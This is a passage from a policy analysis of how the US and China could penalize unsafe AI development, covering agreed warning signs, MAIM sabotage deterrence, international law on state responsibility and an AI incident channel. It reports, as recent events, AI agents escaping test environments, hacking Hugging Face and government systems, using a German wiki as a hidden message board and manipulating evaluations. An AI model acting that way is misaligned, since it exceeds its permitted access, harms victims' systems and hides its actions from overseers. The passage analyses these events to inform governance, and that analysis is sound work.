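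China is also buying few of the chips it is already allowed to buy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can get. China might still want the best chips, since the H200 is only second-tier. But if its leaders have decided to do without American chips, neither the offer nor the threat will have much effect.

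### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the FATF, the body behind the money-laundering lists, has a proposal that doesn't require the two countries to settle who leads. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that they agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and which signs show that one is getting closer. The signs could include:

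- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own.
- Increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations.
- Sharp progress toward dangerous biological or hacking abilities.
- An unusual jump in a developer's use of computing power.
- Development practices that leave people much less able to see what their AI systems are doing.

If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow down or pause. Wagman considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit.

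None of these signs requires a red-line crossing. Most measure progress, and the last is a practice. A careful country would have to slow down too, so the slowdown is not really a penalty. A penalty would be necessary only if a country refused to slow down. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that complying is the rational choice, the same condition as in the worked example.

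Rules that cover only safety work left the developers in Gan's model free to race faster. Including progress among the signs fills that gap, and Wagman's rule would stop those developers at the next threshold.

The leading country would have to pause first. If American companies were six months ahead, a six-month pause at the first threshold would let Chinese companies catch up before they had to pause. China might welcome this, but the United States would probably insist on thresholds too high for its companies to reach soon. The countries could reduce the leader's disadvantage by requiring both to slow down when either reached a threshold, though the trailing country would then have to do so before its own systems had become dangerous.

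### Threats to destroy the computers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on force instead of trade. They argue that the major powers are already in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any country that makes a bid to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The possible responses form a ladder:

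1. Rivals spy on the developer's staff and communications.
2. They secretly degrade training runs, steal models or make chips fail more often.
3. They openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. They attack the buildings physically.
5. They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that defending against all this is impractical. Burying a data center deep underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

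In their account, a country can expect sabotage whenever a rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". A rival might believe this either because the country could lose control of its AI system or because it could keep control and use the system to dominate everyone else. A laboratory with excellent containment might reassure rivals about loss of control but alarm them more about domination.

MAIM therefore penalizes progress at least as much as carelessness, which makes it a poor incentive for safety. If rivals would sabotage any project that got far enough ahead, careful or not, the threat of sabotage, however severe, gives nobody a reason to test more carefully. MAIM could still reduce the danger by slowing everyone down.

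The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear. This objection is especially serious when the trigger is a rival's private belief, because a government would have to guess what its rivals think of a project they can only partly see.

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial answer. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. These would help rivals tell dangerous projects from data centers that only serve customers, and so could prevent some attacks made out of suspicion. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a title that claims MAIM is better than the alternatives, not that it is safe.

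That comparison is the most persuasive part of the 2025 paper's case. The paper argues that states would break a voluntary pause because militaries want the abilities it would forbid. A secretive national project to win the race would be visible from satellites and invite attack. Still, the argument that treaties need a threat behind them does not show that the threat must be sabotage.

MAIM also has a problem with secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs often fail unpredictably, so the victim may not realize that anyone interfered. This lowers the risk of retaliation, but a government that blames a software bug learns nothing about its rival's red lines. If the attackers reveal themselves to communicate those red lines, they bring back the risk of retaliation. An attack that corrupted a model's training data could even make the model more dangerous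 if its developers released it without noticing.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario in which the United States and China make all AI research public, includes a similar threat as part of an agreement. Humanity delays AI that far surpasses people until 2040, dozens of companies catch up to the frontier, and countries deliberately enter what the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". As the phrase suggests, each side could destroy the other's computing power, so a country that broke the agreement could lose the hardware it needed to win.

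This arrangement is closer to a practice-based penalty than MAIM is, because the threat backs up limits that both sides have agreed to and can see each other obeying. A country that kept to the deal would have less reason to fear an attack. But destroying data centers is far more drastic than imposing a tariff, and threatening to do it over poor record-keeping would be absurd. Any such agreement would also need smaller penalties, like Schelling's series of trip wires.

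None of these proposals waits for a crossing:

| Proposal | What triggers the pressure | Likeliest enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Certified national oversight | Practices | A group of large trading countries |
| Chips for a mutual slowdown | Progress now, practices after a deal | The United States |
| Agreed warning signs | Progress and practices, then refusal to brake | The United States and China |
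| Threat of sabotage | Progress, or anything a rival fears | The United States and China |
| Mutually vulnerable computing power | Breaking an agreed limit | The United States and China |

### Punishers who gain from a guilty verdict

If an American official accused China of unsafe AI development, China could point out that American AI systems have already broken into systems in other countries, including those of a close ally's government. Goldstein and Salib recount that, since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki to use as a hidden message board and broke into a nonpublic Australian government health portal. Google revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May. These incidents don't show that Chinese laboratories are safer, because those laboratories may have weaker models or disclose less.

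The larger problem is that the United States would gain from a chip ban on China even if Chinese laboratories were perfectly careful, because the ban would slow a rival's research. China would therefore easily believe the threat of a ban, but would find it much harder to believe a promise to leave it alone if it behaves well. Unless China believes that promise, the threat gives it no reason to improve its safety practices.

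Bessent combined safety and competitive motives in November when he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to hack. He may well be right about the hacking, but a Chinese official could not tell whether a later American accusation was about safety or about keeping the American lead.

States could reduce this suspicion by choosing penalties that don't help the punisher. For example, a country found to be careless might pay a fine into an international safety research fund that neither rival controls. Tariffs that hurt both sides would also be more convincing than a chip ban, because few governments would give up billions of dollars over a charge they had made up. But the prospect of such losses might also deter governments from punishing a country that really had been careless.

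### The cost of punishing a great power

In the worked example, stopping the unsafe practices is worth $60 billion to other countries, and imposing the penalty would cost them $12.5 billion.

If one large country would suffer a quarter of the harm, stopping the danger is worth $15 billion to it. Imposing the penalty alone would leave it $2.5 billion ahead if the penalty worked, but a 50% chance of retaliation costing $10 billion would turn this into an expected loss of $2.5 billion. If four such countries shared the cost, each would pay about $3.1 billion and could absorb up to $11.9 billion in retaliation. Each would also be tempted to leave the penalty to the other three. Trager and colleagues' rule about losing certification is well designed to solve this problem.

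China has shown that it can retaliate. In 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. Rhodium Group expects the US government to settle on a muddled policy between strict and lenient chip controls, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. If it hesitates to impose controls that protect its own lead, it would probably hesitate more to penalize China over a disputed inspection report.

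Small states have even less reason to act alone. A country that would suffer 1% of the harm gains only $0.6 billion by stopping the danger, far less than a deterrent penalty would cost. A few small economies control essential supplies. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, so American laboratories depend on both. But the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over their export. In practice, these supplies have helped the United States restrict China more than they have restrained the United States.

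### Limiting the punisher's discretion

One way to address bias is to make penalties reciprocal, so that the United States and China accept the same rules and each can penalize the other. The United States could withhold chips, and China could withhold rare earths. If either government invented a violation, it would have to expect the other to do the same.

Honest mistakes would remain a problem. Suppose both countries are careful, but each has a 20% chance per year of wrongly accusing the other. The chance that neither does so is 64% in the first year and only 26% over three years. If a second, independent inspection lowered each country's error rate to 4%, as in the earlier example, the chance of three years without a wrongful accusation would rise to 78%. Reciprocity can also lead to too few accusations, because two governments with something to hide may quietly agree not to accuse each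 other.

Automatic triggers would make such silence harder to maintain. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the United Nations lifted sanctions, but any of the major powers in the deal could trigger their return by reporting a serious violation. The sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. Even an automatic penalty may therefore depend on whether governments choose to apply it.

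Tan's proposed deposit would avoid some of this, because someone else would already hold the money. A deposit of $62.5 billion, the minimum penalty in the example without false alarms, would be painful but affordable for the United States or China. The absence of an easily checked safeguard should trigger either the loss of the deposit or a sanction. There should also be time for a quick appeal, since an automatic rule would otherwise penalize a country based on a mistaken inspection.

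Someone still has to establish the facts. IDAIS would rely on an international audit, and Trager and colleagues would rely on the new organization they propose. An outside assessor would be useful even without the power to punish, because it would make it harder for a rival to invent a violation and for a careless country to deny a real one. The assessor's staff could come mainly from countries that aren't in the AI race, although the United States and China would both pressure those countries.

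Assessments, automatic penalties and shared rules partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An assessor's report is easy to ignore unless it triggers a penalty, and an automatic penalty is dangerous if a rival supplies the evidence. Each leading power also has little reason to accept assessments or penalties unless the same rules bind the other.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI risks but have agreed on very little. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Xi Jinping visited Washington that week and said AI should remain "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

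The summit produced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government's version said "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

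An incident channel could conflict with a penalty for unsafe practices, because a warning that a model had escaped would also be evidence of poor containment. One solution would be to forbid using a timely warning as evidence, while still allowing inspectors to find the same failing independently.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and in starting any major military operation. This is a limit on how AI is used, so a threat to punish crossings could plausibly help enforce it. Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards", in AsiaOne's words, but described no inspections or penalties.

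Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on foreign data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes big remaining disagreements over AI chips and export controls. The two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

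Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen gathering, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had set out the American position in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he supported diplomacy but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", and that he rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

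This objection is strongest against a certifying body that could cut off a country's trade, because American voters could not remove its officials. It is weaker against a reciprocal deal in which the United States decides for itself whether to impose a penalty and can withdraw. But letting each government keep more discretion makes it harder for either to trust the other's verdicts.

Other opponents doubt that China would keep a deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before an earlier Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing, says the Chinese government has long sought a dialogue on AI safety but is unlikely to make and keep robust commitments. If that is right, a deal without inspections would restrain only the United States. Goldstein and Salib's argument suggests that China's reluctance may depend partly on the terms, since a deal that kept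 China in second place would give it little reason to comply.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and other opponents of chip restrictions argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and end its dependence on American ones. Using chips as a penalty for unsafe practices would have the same side effect, because each time the United States cut off supplies, China would have more reason to become self-sufficient.

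The case for rejecting limits altogether rests mostly on competition. "Whoever wins with AI wins", Trump told reporters in September. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". If a Chinese lead is the greater danger, any penalty that slows American companies makes the United States less safe. This argument is reasonable when the threat is Chinese hackers or weapons, but much weaker when it is agents escaping from American laboratories, since with a larger American lead the most capable agents to escape would be American.

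## Whether the crossing itself should still be punished

If states penalized unsafe practices instead of crossings, a country whose AI agents broke into foreign banks would face no penalty for the break-in itself. This would be a mistake for limits on use, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because the threat of a penalty can deter a government from choosing to cross them. It is harder to decide whether to punish a crossing that no government chose. States could penalize the crossing as well as the practices behind it, and international law has rules for both.

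### Duties of conduct and duties of result

A duty of conduct requires a state to take proper care, and the state can breach it without harming anyone. A duty of result requires a state to bring about or prevent an outcome, and the state breaches it only if it fails to do so. A rule that states must keep tests of hacking agents off the internet would create a duty of conduct, while a rule that they must let no AI system on their territory break into a foreign network would create a duty of result.

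In its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, rejected the idea that a breach of international law always requires damage to another state. Whether damage is required depends on the duty. If a treaty requires its members to pass a certain law, a member that doesn't pass it is in breach, even if nobody shows a loss. States could therefore write a treaty that makes unsafe AI development a breach in itself.

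A rule against unsafe practices would need careful wording, because a duty to "prevent" crossings could be breached only when a crossing happens. Under Article 14(3) of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the breach of a duty to prevent an event "occurs when the event occurs". UN minutes from 1978 record a blunter proposal by the Italian jurist Roberto Ago, under which a state that failed to prevent an event was not in breach unless the event happened. A later UN draft shows that the International Law Commission deleted that article but kept the rule on timing.

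The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, applied the timing rule in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. The court held that a government breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens and the government clearly failed to do what it could to prevent it. The duty to act begins when the government learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but a government that does nothing is not responsible if the genocide never takes place. Serbia had influence over the killers and did not use it, so the court found a breach. It awarded no money, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian pressure would have stopped the massacre.

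A state therefore breaches this duty only if it was careless and the event it had to prevent occurred. An AI treaty that only required states to prevent crossings might work the same way, in which case it would have given other countries no grounds for a complaint against the United States in June 2026.

### Breaches that harm nobody

The commission took a different approach in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, another set of articles from 2001. These articles cover the period before harm occurs, partly because compensation often can't restore what people have lost. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimize the risk. It must assess dangerous projects before authorizing them and warn any neighbors an accident might affect.

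The articles define risk to include a low probability of disaster, which suits AI well. But they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so a break-in that only stole data might not count. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, and they disagree about whether a general duty of care applies to hacking from their territory.

In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, the ICJ held that Uruguay had breached its treaty duty to inform, even though Argentina failed to prove that a Uruguayan mill had unlawfully polluted the river the two countries share. Uruguay had authorized the mill before giving their joint river commission the information the treaty required. The court also explained that proper care requires a government to adopt suitable rules, enforce them, and monitor the companies they apply to, including private ones. A government that passed a strict AI law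 and then left its regulator without staff would fail this test.

In July 2025, the court applied the same reasoning to the climate in a non-binding advisory opinion. Under the opinion, a state may break the law by failing to take proper care, for example by not regulating private companies' emissions, even though emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself. A practice-based penalty rests on a similar theory, since it holds a government responsible for how it supervises its companies.

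A government could not use its own law as a defense. Under Article 3 of the articles on state responsibility, conduct can be lawful at home and still breach an international duty. If a treaty required the United States to check dangerous models before testing, the fact that American law makes such reviews voluntary would not excuse a failure to do them.

All this makes a breach fairly easy to establish on paper, but the consequences can be slight. The ICJ refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill and held that declaring Uruguay in breach of the treaty was a sufficient remedy. It did much the same in 2015, in a case about a road Costa Rica had built along the Nicaraguan border without a proper environmental assessment. Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm.

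### What other states may lawfully do

A state in breach must stop, and it must repair any injury it caused. If it refuses, an injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts such as suspending a trade commitment. Under the commission's articles, the injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. It may not use force, which rules out bombing data centers. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. They are meant to make the other state comply, not to punish it, so they must end when it complies.

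A $62.5 billion fine for last year's unsafe tests would not qualify as a countermeasure. Weekly sanctions that ended once the laboratories fixed their containment might, but the offending state could object that even these were excessive when nobody had been harmed. After a destructive crossing, other states could justify much larger countermeasures. The general law therefore leaves more room to respond to crossings than to unsafe practices, although a threat to punish practices would deter better.

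It is also unclear who counts as injured before anything has gone wrong. Under the articles, a breach of a treaty injures all the other members if it radically changes the position of every one of them, and the commission's example is a disarmament treaty. An AI treaty might qualify, since members would be slowing down only because their rivals were too. If it didn't, other members could still demand that the unsafe practices stop, but the articles leave open whether they could take countermeasures.

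States can avoid most of these limits. They can take unfriendly steps that no rule forbids, such as refusing to sell chips when no agreement obliges them to sell. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it doesn't require a breach. States can also write the penalty into the treaty, since the International Law Commission notes that they may agree on special consequences for a breach in place of the ordinary ones. Tan's deposit would work this way, because each state would agree to the terms before paying.

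### Two careless states, one crossing

Suppose Country A and Country B let their companies run the same dangerous test on AI agents. Country A's agents escape and cripple a foreign payment system, while Country B's happen not to find a way out. Because the two governments behaved identically, penalizing both for allowing the test seems fairer than penalizing only Country A for the crossing.

Criminal punishment often depends on luck. The philosopher David Lewis examined this in "The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance" (1989). In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee kills his enemy and is executed for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence.

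Lewis looked for a sense in which both men receive the same punishment. A court could make everyone guilty of an attempted killing draw straws, and execute those who draw a short one. If the odds match the risk each man imposed on his victim, they all receive the same sentence, exposure to that risk, even though only some die. The court could get the odds right by re-enacting the crime with the offender as the target. It would be simpler to use the original shot as the draw, and a law that executes killers and imprisons those who miss has the same effect. Lewis called this a penal lottery, and did not claim to know whether it was just.

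The lottery has a practical advantage when applied to AI. Inspectors can't calculate how much a lapse raises the risk of a crossing, so under a practice-based penalty they might punish a trivial lapse as heavily as a terrible one. A crossing-based penalty doesn't require this calculation, because governments that run larger risks will have more crossings and so be punished more often.

But the odds of punishment match the risk a country took only if all crossings are equally likely to be discovered. A country with a free press and open companies would be punished more often than a secretive country that ran the same risk. A careful country can also suffer a crossing through bad luck, whereas both of Lewis's gunmen were guilty. And even a fair lottery may deter poorly, because a government that believes its laboratories are safe doesn't think it is risking punishment.

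Victims should be able to claim compensation whether or not anyone was careless. Under a 1972 convention on space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it does on the ground, however careful the state was. In 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. States could agree on a similar rule for AI, under which the country responsible for an AI system would pay for the damage the system caused but would not also be punished if it had taken proper care.

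### Practices that no inspector saw

The best reason to keep a penalty for crossings is that inspectors will miss some unsafe practices. A laboratory may be secret, or its staff may turn off an alarm after the inspectors leave. A crossing may then be the first sign that anything was wrong.

Economists have generally favored combining regulation with liability. In Shavell's 1983 model, the two together usually work better than either alone. A minimum standard requires some care even from parties that could never pay for the harm or that expect to escape a lawsuit. Liability gives parties that could do unusually large harm a reason to go beyond the minimum. "Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation" (1990), by Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson, reaches a related result. In its model, some people take too little care because they aren't sure how much a court will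 demand after an accident, and a minimum standard corrects this. In both models, the best minimum standard is lower with liability than without it.

A lower minimum would help with AI, since rival governments could more easily agree on and inspect a short list of safeguards. How much lower depends on the strength of the penalty for crossings, and the earlier ceiling of $500 billion keeps that penalty fairly weak. In the worked example, cutting safety adds a 3% chance of a crossing, and crossings are penalized half the time, so a $500 billion penalty adds $7.5 billion to the expected cost of cutting safety. The smallest practice-based penalty that deters cutting safety then falls from $62.5 billion to about $53.1 billion. But a careful state with a 1% yearly chance of a crossing would expect to lose $2.5 billion a year through no fault of its own.

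States could improve on this by penalizing a crossing only when investigators found unsafe practices behind it. A careful state would pay nothing if the investigators judged it correctly. A careless state would face the penalty for any crossing, including the 1% a year that might have happened even with care. Its expected cost would rise to $10 billion, and the smallest practice-based penalty that would deter carelessness would fall to $50 billion. This is roughly the rule in the Bosnian case, plus a separate penalty for carelessness that has not yet led to a crossing.

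The penalty for crossings would be the only deterrent to hidden shortcuts. Each percentage point of added risk would cost a government $2.5 billion a year on average. That would deter a shortcut worth $3 billion that added two points of risk, but not one worth $50 billion that added three.

A crossing also produces evidence. The victim has records of the intrusion, and other governments have a reason to demand the developer's records. The public learned of OpenAI's warnings in May and June only after the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators may judge the laboratory too harshly, though, because an alarm looks much more obvious once people know what followed. They should apply standards that states had agreed on beforehand.

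Governments can also lie about their intentions. If accidental crossings went unpunished, a government that used AI agents to attack a rival's power grid would call it a laboratory accident, and the rival would struggle to prove that an official had ordered the attack. A substantial penalty for careless crossings would make this lie less useful.

### When compliance becomes immunity

If states penalized only the practices on an agreed list, a country that avoided those practices could not be punished, whatever its AI systems did. Its companies could ignore a newly discovered danger until negotiators updated the list. AI changes so quickly that any list would soon have gaps.

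American courts usually don't allow this kind of immunity. A company that met every safety regulation can use that as evidence of care, but a jury may still find it negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. There are exceptions, such as *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device barred patients' state-law suits claiming the device was unsafe. One argument for this exception is that regulators have already weighed the device's benefits against its dangers, while a jury sees mainly the injured patient.

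That argument is much weaker for AI. Federal regulators examine such a device in detail before approving it, but an AI inspector who confirms that a test environment is offline and monitored has not weighed the overall danger of the test. Passing the inspection therefore shouldn't protect a state from every later claim.

Still, if a state faced the same penalty after a crossing whether or not it had followed the rules, it would have less reason to follow them. One compromise would be to presume that a compliant state had been careful. Investigators could overturn this presumption by showing that its government knew, or should have known, of a serious danger outside the list and did nothing. Without the words "should have known", which echo the ICJ's test for genocide, governments would have a reason to avoid asking their companies about such dangers.

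### Would states report more readily?

The most appealing reason to drop the penalty for crossings is that governments might then admit them. A country whose agents have escaped could tell others what to look for while they could still shut the agents out. But if admitting the escape would cost it $500 billion, it might say nothing and hope that nobody traced the agents back to it.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's "Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior" (1994) shows that a law can encourage confessions without losing its deterrent effect if it charges those who confess slightly less than they would expect to pay by keeping quiet. Suppose the practice-based penalty is $75 billion and inspectors find 80% of violations, so silence costs $60 billion on average. If the penalty for confessing is $55 billion, a government that has cut safety would rather confess. But cutting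 safety gains it only $50 billion, so it would do better not to cut safety at all. If confessing carried no penalty, the government could cut safety and report it every year, and keep the gain.

Dropping the penalty for crossings would not be enough to make reporting attractive, because a report of an escape is also evidence of bad containment. If the penalty for unsafe practices is $62.5 billion and the chance of detection is 80%, a careless government expects to lose $50 billion by staying silent. If it warns other countries that its agents have escaped, inspectors will almost certainly find the unsafe practices, and it will lose the full $62.5 billion. The government therefore expects to save about $12.5 billion by staying silent, even with no penalty for the crossing.

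A treaty could solve this by halving the practice-based penalty for a government that gives a timely warning. Giving a warning would then cost the government about $31 billion, well below the $50 billion expected cost of staying silent. The discount would hardly weaken deterrence, because a careless government has a crossing to report in only about four years out of a hundred. Raising the full penalty by about $1 billion would offset the lost deterrence.

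Another solution is to penalize a crossing only if the government knew about it and hid it. This would encourage governments to disclose crossings, which a penalty on every crossing discourages. If other states traced half of all hidden crossings, any penalty above $25 billion would, on average, outweigh the $12.5 billion a government saves by staying silent.

The ICJ imposed a duty to warn in its first case, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946. The court never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and warned nobody. A government would be in a similar position if its companies' AI agents were running uncontrolled on foreign networks, even if it had never wanted them there.

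Aviation has tested whether people report more when they don't fear punishment. In December 1974, an airliner's crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, but word of it had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered pilots some immunity for reporting errors, but many didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names. The FAA generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

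Denmark's experience suggests that such protection can greatly increase reporting. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year before a 2001 law made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, and more than 900 in the first year afterward. The law also made it an offense not to report, so immunity was not the only cause, and more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. But many incidents had clearly gone unreported before.

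Aviation can exclude accidents from the protection it gives to people who report safety problems because nobody can hide a crash. A developer can often hide an AI agent's escape, or at least not admit that the agent was its own, so a warning about an AI crossing needs more protection than a report of a plane crash. A government that wants the affected country to act within hours also can't send its warning anonymously to a neutral agency.

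### The US–Chinese warning channel

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on at their September summit could carry such warnings. On September 20, 2026, a few days before the summit, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The headline wrongly credits both countries with the proposal. Bessent said the two countries' talks had also covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyber and biological threats from non-state groups (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

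Bessent gave more detail in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that either government could quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. The two countries would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

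As long as it is unclear what follows an alert, officials on both sides have a reason to delay sending one. For now, the two governments should promise not to penalize each other for anything they report in time. They would give up little deterrence, since they have no agreed safety standard to enforce. The promise should not cover deliberate attacks or prevent victims from claiming compensation.

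If they later add a penalty, one for knowingly hiding a crossing would be a sensible start. They would need to define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it. If the deadline ran from the moment the government found out, a government could avoid it by staying ignorant, so each would also have to make its companies report promptly. In July, OpenAI made its public announcement a day after it first had evidence that its agents might be the attackers, but by then the attack had been over for a week, so a duty to report known crossings would have done little to stop it. A duty to report unexplained escapes from test environments might have alerted the US government in May or June.

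Bessent's view of who is responsible is hard to reconcile with such a duty. In an interview that Brown reports, he said that government reviews of models were voluntary, though the administration reserved the right to intervene, and that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility. That policy may work within the United States, but the Chinese government can't hold OpenAI to a promise the American government made.

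The channel should also carry warnings about the other country's models. Bessent mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company that might have been the first to notice. A government would also be less tempted to hide an escape if it knew its rival might already have the evidence.

A penalty for unsafe practices could come last, once the shared work on testing had produced a few standards that both sides could check. By then each government might have sent several warnings, and the treaty would have to specify how long a warning protected the country that sent it from punishment. A country that reported the same kind of escape four times would have been careless, even though it was honest about each one. The treaty could reasonably protect the first warning fully, give the country a deadline to fix the problem, and impose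 the penalty if it missed that deadline. After a second escape, the country could no longer claim that it hadn't known about the problem.
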